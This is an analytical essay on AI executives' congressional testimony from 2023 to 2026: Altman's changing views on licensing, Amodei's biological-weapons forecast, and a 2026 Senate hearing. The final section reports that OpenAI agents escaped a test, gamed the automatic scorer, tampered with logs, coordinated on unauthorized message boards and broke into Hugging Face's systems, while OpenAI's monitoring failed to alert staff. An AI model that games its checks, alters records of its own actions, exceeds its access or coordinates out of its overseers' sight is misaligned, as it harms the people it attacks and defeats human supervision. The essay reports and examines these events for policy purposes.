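Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarized this exchange as Altman rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before releasing them. That summary can mislead, because Cruz had asked about approval by the government. Altman later told Senator John Hickenlooper that testing by outside experts was a critical part of OpenAI's process. He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on how risky an application is. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set standards for AI, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said he did not think so, though it could be helpful.

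Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not. He said some policy was good but that, having "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that it could go too far. He attributed his change of mind to concern about the harm regulation could do, and did not say that AI had turned out to be less dangerous.

A lawmaker who heard only the 2023 hearing would probably have believed that the best-known AI company wanted the government to license its future models, and that the main dangers were false information, manipulation and lost jobs, with something worse possible later. After only the 2025 hearing, the same lawmaker would probably have thought the main danger was losing to China, and that strict regulation would make this more likely. Neither hearing showed how likely Altman thought a catastrophe was. Someone who heard both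 would have known to give more weight to his support for independent testing, which he expressed to both committees, than to his views on licensing, which had changed with the setting.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began asking for more federal regulation but still opposed mandatory government approval of AI models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on June 3, proposed a national framework based on what state safety laws had in common. It also proposed a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The next day, Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Altman would lobby against requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model and would instead ask for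 more money for government testing.

The company then turned to the states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, welcomed safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois as the beginnings of a national standard. In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier models, which the governor had signed in September 2025.

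The firmest statement came on September 9, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and asked Congress to pass it before adjourning. The rules would require common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. They would apply only to the handful of well-funded companies with the most capable models. Lehane also wanted governments to set shared standards for when AI development should slow down or stop.

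The statement contains no request for licensing. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed evaluation "gates" before deployment among the company's demands, but Lehane mentions such a gate only as something OpenAI had set up for itself before letting more of its staff use its Astra model. An independent assessor could find a model dangerous without having the power to forbid its release, and Lehane left open who, if anyone, would have that power.

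| | May 2023 | May 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government permission | A license for models above a threshold, which an agency could revoke | Approval in advance would be "disastrous" | Not requested; OpenAI had opposed it in June |
| Testing | Required tests and independent audits | Outside testing useful; federal standards not needed but possibly helpful | Required tests and independent assessment |
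| Main reason given | Future models could do great harm | Strict rules could cost America its lead | Capabilities had jumped, and AI was speeding up AI research |

Lehane published his statement as a company blog post, so no senator could question him about it. But he admitted that the leading AI companies largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks, and he wrote that publicly accountable standards should replace this system.

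### Why the position changed

New evidence about risk is a poor explanation for Altman's change of position on licensing. In 2023 he said that licensing would be needed as AGI approached, and that this might take a long time. In his 2025 written statement, he was confident that AGI would arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. By his 2023 reasoning, the time for licensing was getting closer, yet he had stopped asking for it. He could have reconciled the two positions by showing that models had proved easier to control than he had expected, but he presented no such evidence in his written statement or when he explained his change of mind to Schatz.

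Altman did have new evidence about the effects of regulation. He told Senator Eric Schmitt that OpenAI often could not offer new features in the European Union at launch because of the long process required there. The delays hurt users and the company. They are a reason to make any approval process quick, and possibly a reason not to have one, but they are not evidence of how dangerous the models are.

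The evidence about risk fits the 2026 change much better. Lehane cited Astra's capabilities and research in which AI agents completed some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design ever more capable successors without human help. He said this was not yet happening, but AI was already speeding up parts of the research. OpenAI also endorsed four more California bills that day. Lehane wrote that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them but had reconsidered because of the jump in capabilities. Outsiders could also see signs of trouble. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that models from several developers, including OpenAI, had gotten into external systems during testing, which had led to calls for tighter rules.

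The change of audience may partly explain Altman's 2025 testimony. Many senators from both parties on the 2023 subcommittee regretted failing to regulate social media. In 2025 Altman faced a chairman who opposed regulation and an administration that, as Lima-Strong noted, had made removing barriers to AI a priority. He told the committee that Cruz's opening statement had inspired him and that he did not want to live in Europe either. But the audience cannot explain everything, because Republicans still held the presidency and both houses of Congress in September 2026, when OpenAI asked for binding rules. The company was not simply repeating what the party in power wanted to hear, though public concern and new state laws may have made it easier to ask.

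The senators' questions also explain some of the contrast. In 2023 Graham asked whether powerful tools should need a license, just after describing the dangers of letting anyone build a nuclear plant. In 2025 Cruz asked about a "heavy handed" process, just after blaming Europe's standards for killing its technology industry. Both questions invited agreement, and Altman agreed with both. He gave a more moderate answer when Schatz asked a more neutral question. But the wording of the questions doesn't fully explain the reversal, because Altman had proposed licensing in his 2023 opening statement before any senator asked about it, and OpenAI publicly opposed government approval in June 2026 without prompting from Cruz.

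Commercial interest is harder to test as an explanation because it can fit all three positions. In 2023, a future licensing system would have cost OpenAI little immediately, and supporting it won the company goodwill. By 2025, OpenAI was releasing products to hundreds of millions of people and raising money for huge data centers, so a delay in approval would have been expensive. In 2026, OpenAI was preparing to go public, according to The Star, and already faced a growing number of state laws. A single national standard could make its costs more predictable and also bind its competitors. An expert quoted by Fortune in August thought preventing harm might be only part of the reason for OpenAI's request to California.

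The best evidence for the commercial explanation is that OpenAI supported licensing when a license was a distant prospect and opposed it once delays would have hurt its business. The change in 2025 was therefore probably driven by the cost of regulation and a friendlier audience for deregulation, while growing evidence of risk was probably at least an important reason for the change in 2026. Lawmakers could test the explanation for 2026 by asking OpenAI which findings changed its mind, when they did so, and what result would lead it to accept a government veto over a release.

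### Licensing in Congress

Licensing had its best chance in Congress in September 2023, when Blumenthal and Hawley published a bipartisan framework for an AI law. They proposed requiring companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, which would run a licensing system. The framework also included Hawley's preferred remedy, a right to sue for people harmed by AI. Because it was an outline rather than a bill, it left open practical questions such as how capable a model would have to be to need a license and how quickly the oversight body would have to decide.

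The two senators held another hearing on September 12, with Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of Nvidia and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). It came a day before the first of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a separate series of meetings on what Congress should do about AI. Senator Welch had told Altman in May that he and Senator Michael Bennet would reintroduce a bill for a commission to oversee digital technology.

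Congress did not turn any of these plans into a licensing law. By the time Altman testified in 2025, licensing had lost much of its support, even among Democrats. Schatz said he did not think anybody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style approval in advance. The senators who had welcomed Altman's proposal in 2023 could no longer cite his support, but his change of position probably mattered less than the new majority's opposition to regulation.

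Bills on frontier AI returned in 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte, would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier models. Its full name refers to risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, which is close to what OpenAI requested in September. At the time of that request, The Star reported, Congress had still not enacted any federal AI framework.

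## Dario Amodei's 2023 testimony on biological weapons

On July 25, 2023, ten weeks after Altman's first hearing, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the same Senate subcommittee that in two to three years AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Unlike Altman, he specified how a catastrophe could happen and when. The period he gave ended in July 2026, so anyone can now compare his forecast with what happened.

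### The claim and the study behind it

Making a biological weapon involves some steps that people cannot learn from a search engine or a textbook, and Amodei told the senators that this helps keep the public safe. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could supply the missing expertise. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that the models of the time could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from those models, he saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI systems could supply "all the missing pieces" unless suitable guardrails were in place.

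The claim changed during the hearing. Amodei, testifying under oath, left the condition about guardrails out of his opening statement, the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript shows. He later told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", a stronger claim than saying there was a substantial risk. Near the end he gave the dates as "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", and restored the condition that nothing restrained what people could do with AI. The written version is the fairest to score because he had time to choose his words.

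Amodei called the extrapolation straightforward, but he gave the senators figures for only part of it. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that training methods became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that effective computing power would grow roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between about 30 and 8,000 times over the forecast period. The senators had to rely on his judgment about how much growth it would take to turn unreliable biological advice into reliable advice.

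Amodei described the study's findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any interested senator. He did not explain why, but a full account of where AI could help might have helped an attacker. He added that Anthropic had briefed a number of government officials, who all found the results disquieting. In his testimony, he gave no number of experts, no scores and no comparison with people who had only a search engine. No senator asked for these at the hearing, although Blumenthal mentioned a separate conversation with Amodei about the tests. Secrecy is reasonable in weapons research, but it left the public unable to judge the strength of the study.

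Amodei asked Congress for three kinds of policy:

- security for the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, with strict cybersecurity rules for developers such as Anthropic
- safety tests that new models must pass during development and before release, starting with national security risks such as biology
- public money for NIST and for a proposed national AI research resource, because the science of testing was still in its infancy

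Amodei warned that rigorous testing standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which he said might be necessary. A slowdown would hurt Anthropic as well as its rivals, so this part of his testimony is the hardest to dismiss as advertising.

### What Bengio and Russell added

Two professors testified beside Amodei. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade studying how people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

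Bengio supported Amodei's mechanism more firmly than his date. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that AI would put dangerous abilities within reach of many more non-experts, and that people could already use existing systems as harmful tools. When Blumenthal said that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, Bengio answered that it could take a few years or a couple of decades, since nobody can predict research. He gave no separate date for biological weapons.

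*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) cited publicly available evidence from an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots took only an hour to give students disturbing information about potential pandemic agents. The experiment measured what people could find out, but didn't test what they could do in a laboratory. Russell also trusted extrapolation less than Amodei did, at least for AI in general. He thought more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI.

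His remedy was harsher than Amodei's. He wanted the government to remove from the market any system that helps terrorists build biological weapons, until its developer could show that the system would never do so again. He expected the threat of going out of business to make companies learn how their systems work.

The professors' support counted for more than a second executive's would have, because they had no AI model to sell. But neither was a biologist, and neither said he had seen Anthropic's results. All three witnesses had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody on the panel had a reason to ask whether a lack of knowledge was what stopped most would-be attackers.

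### How senators used the date

Unlike Altman's warning in May that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world," Amodei's forecast gave senators a deadline they could compare with the time a remedy would take. When Hawley asked about America's dependence on chips from Taiwan, Amodei said that moving production to the United States looked likely to take five to seven years, while some very dangerous uses of AI were only two or three years away. A senator could conclude that new factories would come too late to help with the biological risk, and that testing had to begin before they were built.

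The forecast also gave Congress something specific to test for. Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic, which had used biosecurity experts, with a company that he said had basically used graduate students for the same task. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers, and Amodei broadly agreed. A witness who names a date also risks being wrong in public. Lawmakers can check a dated forecast, unlike an undated warning, and use the result to decide how far to trust that witness in future.

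Unfortunately, the number got more attention than its qualifications. Blumenthal, who had read the written statements, opened the hearing by saying that some of the witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, possibly less. He left out the upper end of the range, the uncertainty and the condition about guardrails. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* presented the biological threat as the day's main news, although the senators' first questions were about elections, Google's stake in Anthropic, scams and privacy.

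### What the models know

It is hard to judge whether AI has supplied "all the missing pieces" because Amodei did not say publicly which pieces he meant. The phrase also combines three things that may not occur together: a model having the relevant knowledge, a novice being able to use that knowledge in a laboratory, and an attack becoming more likely.

Models have gained knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, planning laboratory procedures and troubleshooting them. Those tests can exaggerate a model's usefulness to beginners, because experts write many of the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may miss wrong answers.

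Models also remained unreliable for longer than their test scores suggested. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND re-examined the chat transcripts from a laboratory experiment that Hong and colleagues ran in mid-2025. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that such advice had become more accurate by 2026. Amodei's phrase "incompletely and unreliably" was therefore still a fair description two years after the hearing, but less so after three.

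Anthropic judges its own models against thresholds for biological risk and reports the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

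These decisions fit the forecast well, and the first came 22 months after the hearing. But Amodei's company made both the forecast and the judgments, and it had only been unable to rule out the danger, which is different from finding it. Anthropic had some commercial reason to decide the other way, since stricter safeguards can turn away legitimate biologists. It also based its decisions on more than quizzes. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), most earlier studies tested models with single questions, while Anthropic ran longer trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.

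### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

The best public test of what novices can do with AI ran from late June to late August 2025, two years after Amodei's testimony. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

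Participants worked without instruction for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests, so the trial came close to the world without guardrails in Amodei's forecast.

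The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

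The other results weakly suggest that AI helped. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance, and people with AI succeeded at that task about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

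The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Claude Opus 4 was among the models available to participants, but the result does not contradict Anthropic's caution about it, because the trial also could not rule out significant help.

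The experiment was easier in some ways than a real weapons project would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one continuous process. Other features of the experiment held the AI group back. Its members had four hours of training in using the models and no access to them between sessions, and 40 percent never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. One of the trial's two funders was an industry group of AI developers, which the researchers consulted on the design but which had no authority over it.

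The trial's largest limitation is its date, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on would-be attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to require hands-on teaching. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be the most useful test of the last year of Amodei's forecast.

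### Whether an attack has become likelier

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Amodei's forecast, however, was about people who use AI. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts by users who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. A Greek summary of a New York Times analysis, enikos.gr's *New York Times*, reports that worrying requests about pathogens appeared to come from state laboratories abroad. If so, those users were not the unskilled attackers Amodei had in mind.

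Terrorist groups have also used chatbots, so far for conventional weapons. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research showing that Boko Haram militants used several companies' AI tools, including to design explosive devices.

Experts disagree about how much the risk has changed. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told The New York Times that chatbots' net effect on biological risk had been relatively limited so far. He thinks this could change as developers improve models designed for biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, an organization that warns of catastrophic risk from AI, told The Irish Times that a large-scale biological weapons incident was possible within the next year.

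The absence of an attack is weak evidence about who is right, because such attacks are so rare. Only 0.02 percent of terrorist attacks in history have used biological agents, according to a study cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. If AI had doubled the yearly chance of a major biological attack from 1 percent to 2 percent (invented numbers), the chance of three years without one would have fallen only from 97 percent to 94 percent. Developers have also added safeguards, such as vetting people who want access to advanced biological abilities, so it is hard to tell whether the safeguards worked or the forecast was a false alarm.

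Amodei was right that models would soon have much more of the relevant knowledge. He probably overestimated what that knowledge would let novices do by 2025. Nobody yet knows whether it will enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks, as he warned.

### From the hearing to DNA screening

Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and a law could require them to check each order and customer for signs of danger. Amodei did not ask for such a law in 2023. Bengio came closest to doing so. He described a scenario in which a future AI system orders DNA online and hires people to assemble a pathogen, and he recommended monitoring and restricting how biotechnology companies share sensitive data and create modified organisms.

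Biosecurity experts soon raised the subject with Congress too. In November 2023 Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked a Senate subcommittee to commission a rapid assessment of whether President Biden's new executive order on AI adequately addressed the most serious biological risks or whether Congress had to act. He also wanted developers to test risky models and a government agency to audit them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows how easily a new president can remove safeguards that rest on an executive order.

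In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders and customers. Klobuchar had attended the 2023 hearing. It may have influenced the bill, but the transcript is poor evidence that it did, because her questions that day were about elections, scams and researchers' access to data.

Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that two think tanks organized the letter and that dozens of experts in the life sciences and national security also signed it. The signers wanted sellers to keep records of what they sell and to whom, so that investigators could trace a dangerous order. Some DNA manufacturers were among the signers. Many manufacturers already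 screen voluntarily, so a law would mainly burden competitors that do not.

The letter came at the end of Amodei's forecast period, but its language was more cautious than his. The signers wrote of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". In 2023, Amodei had warned of a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply all the missing knowledge by about that time.

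The request also placed a much smaller burden on AI developers. DNA sellers would do the screening, whereas the tests that Amodei proposed in 2023 could have delayed his own products. Screening is still useful because it works whatever model an attacker uses, including one that a developer has released for anyone to modify. But lawmakers learn less about how worried a company is when it asks for rules on another industry than when it asks for rules on itself.

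By late November 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Biosecurity experts responded with "tempered praise", according to a report in the journal Science listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Amodei's main request in 2023 was that powerful models pass safety tests before release. This was still not federal law in September 2026, when OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing.

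## The Senate hearing on rogue AI agents in September 2026

Altman and Amodei warned of future harms when they testified in 2023, but the Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026 was about an incident that had already happened. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers. The senators heard from the head of an organization that had reviewed the incident, a former OpenAI researcher and three other experts, but from nobody currently at OpenAI or any other developer.

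### The insiders' hearing of September 2024

The Senate had held a similar panel two years earlier. On September 17, 2024, the Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Altman and Amodei called four former AI company insiders. Helen Toner, by then at CSET, had sat on OpenAI's board. William Saunders had been a researcher at OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell had been one at Google. David Evan Harris, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked at Meta.

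The two senators in charge explained why they wanted such witnesses. In Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, Hawley complained that the executives who had testified always seemed to have a large financial interest in their rosy predictions. He thought the new witnesses had a smaller one. Blumenthal said Altman had privately assured him, in his office, that there would be safeguards against the dangers, including red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Blumenthal wanted to hear from people who knew how the companies had treated safety in practice.

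*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) describes a gap between what people said inside the leading AI companies and what the public heard, above all about AGI, which many insiders took seriously as a near-term goal. Saunders testified that for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An executive is unlikely to volunteer such a claim, and because it concerns the past, OpenAI's records could confirm or refute it.

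These witnesses were not neutral either. Toner had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, so a senator had some reason to ask whether that dispute affected her view of the company. But her claim about what insiders believed did not depend on her opinion of Altman, and employees could confirm or deny it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later. The attack had peaked between July 11 and 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

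OpenAI published a 37-page account on August 26. It had been testing the agents on cybersecurity problems, a few of which may have been impossible to solve. The agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and computing power to spend on one of these possibly unsolvable problems. An unreleased prototype led the attack together with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. Both ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products.

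Some of this was against the company's interest. OpenAI admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its account showed that its monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test. Such admissions can be expensive if a company is sued, and on September 29 an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the breach. The company called the case meritless. But Forlini noted that OpenAI's account left out the instructions the researchers had given the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the test had encouraged the behavior.

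On the same day, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page review that OpenAI had requested. According to a summary by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, one of the three investigators, the agents needed less than four hours to find a way to cheat on any problem in the test (Greenblatt, 2026). They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their answers, and tried to tamper with the logs. About 1,200 agents helped one another on an unauthorized message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

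The review also corrected the explanation of why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI had reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The second explanation is more worrying for lawmakers because agents that alter the record of their own actions damage the evidence people need to supervise them. The agents' written reasoning suggests, though, that they were mostly trying to fool a scoring program rather than their human supervisors.

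### What the reviewers could not see

The investigators had little time and a narrow assignment. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, Semafor reported. OpenAI limited the review to July 7 to 13, although the events leading to the attack had begun in May. The investigators could not run the prototype that led the attack, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers. They had so much text that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze it.

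OpenAI could remove information from the review before publication. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of the investigators' report, in which they say that, apart from the removals they noted, the company took out nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful but covers only the material they were asked to examine. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* describes reports that the company's agents had also communicated through a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites.

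METR had asked for much more access in July, when it proposed that outside experts investigating such incidents should be able to run the models involved and study their training data to find out why the agents misbehaved. Without that access, the review provides little evidence about how often similar things happen at OpenAI, or whether a change in training would prevent them, though it is strong evidence about what the agents did in one week.

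METR's judgment was easier to trust because its study that spring had described something close to the July attack. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

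### Congress asks for answers

Lawmakers had reacted before anyone outside OpenAI knew these details. Two days after the company admitted responsibility, members of Congress were proposing one bill to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Lawmakers could justify both bills without predicting a catastrophe.

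Nineteen House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson on August 10 to have the chief executives of the largest American AI companies testify. According to MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026), they wanted to know what had caused the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, whether the companies had been negligent, and what rules would prevent a repeat. As the minority party, the Democrats could not schedule such a hearing themselves.

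As of early December 2026, no chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta appears to have testified to Congress that year. The companies sent other people or no one. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* lists a Google vice president and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, among the witnesses at a House hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June, before the breach. Huang of Nvidia testified in December, but about smuggled chips.

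### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and posted a warning on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Mint, he added that many executives and senior researchers spoke carefully to the press but expressed fear in private. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity when he left.

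Several people still working at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade as more than 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. By September 10, another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, and Josh Engels of Google had announced that they were resigning too.

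Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic believed AI could cause extinction, but he did not agree that the company was behaving irresponsibly. He thought it was trying its best but had no plan for controlling AI much more capable than people. Lawmakers had good evidence of what some researchers believed, because several had said so under their own names. Coxon's complaint that executives sounded calmer in public than in private also made it less likely that the warnings were advertising. Whether the companies were reckless was still in dispute.

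Congress's reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included members who seldom spoke about AI, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for action. Ted Cruz, who had promised in 2025 to remove barriers to AI, pointed on television to legislation on its "catastrophic risks". But one senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility.

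The warnings changed what members said more than what their leaders did. Johnson said on September 13 that Congress could not rush, and the next day President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Coxon himself was fairly cautious about legislation. In a television interview that weekend, he said Congress should let the companies regulate themselves while it worked out a longer-term system. He thought the companies' leaders sincerely wanted to slow down, as Amodei and Altman had just said they did.

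### Hawley's investigation and Sanders's briefing

Hawley opened an investigation the day after Coxon's posts. In a letter to Altman dated September 9, he asked 16 questions and demanded records of how OpenAI handled rogue AI activity, all by October 1. He accused the company of redacting important details and of recklessly continuing its tests after it noticed the agents misbehaving. Blumenthal sent a separate letter about reports that the agents had used public websites to coordinate.

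No reply from OpenAI to Hawley's questions appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the company met the deadline. A private reply could help the subcommittee, but nobody else could check it against the two reports of August 26.

Most of the evidence in Hawley's letter concerned what OpenAI's agents had done and what the company knew. He also cited three Anthropic researchers who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. A personal estimate posted on social media had become part of the case for a Senate investigation in about a day.

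A week later, Hawley and Blumenthal sent another letter, asking Senate leaders for a vote on their existing bill for a federal program to test advanced AI. In the part quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they cited only the incidents and wrote that the hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do. Because the breach and the resignations came so close together, nobody can say how much each influenced Congress. The breach probably did more to shape the bills, since it showed what a law would have to make companies monitor and report, while Coxon's posts brought more members into the debate.

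Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who often warns about AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution; and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Cotra could tell senators what she had seen in the agents' transcripts. But because the briefing was private, neither OpenAI nor a sceptical expert could respond to what the speakers said.

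### The hearing of September 30

Hawley's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census held the hearing, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). All five witnesses testified under oath.

| Witness | Position | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter | President of METR | More public information about AI capabilities, safeguards and incidents |
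| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Independent evaluators with the same access as employees |
| Paul Ohm | Law professor at Georgetown University | Liability for serious harm without proof of fault |
| Kurt Gaudette | Senior vice president of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company | Better information sharing and a clear federal contact during attacks |
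| Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive director of the AI Futures Project and a former OpenAI researcher | Mandatory disclosure and less computing power for automating AI research |

Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). That was short notice for sworn testimony about an incident already in court. OpenAI also said it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, but there is no transcript of those meetings, and no senator at the hearing could ask the company why it had limited METR to a single week of activity. The day before the hearing, Trump and Johnson met AI executives behind closed doors, and companies signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

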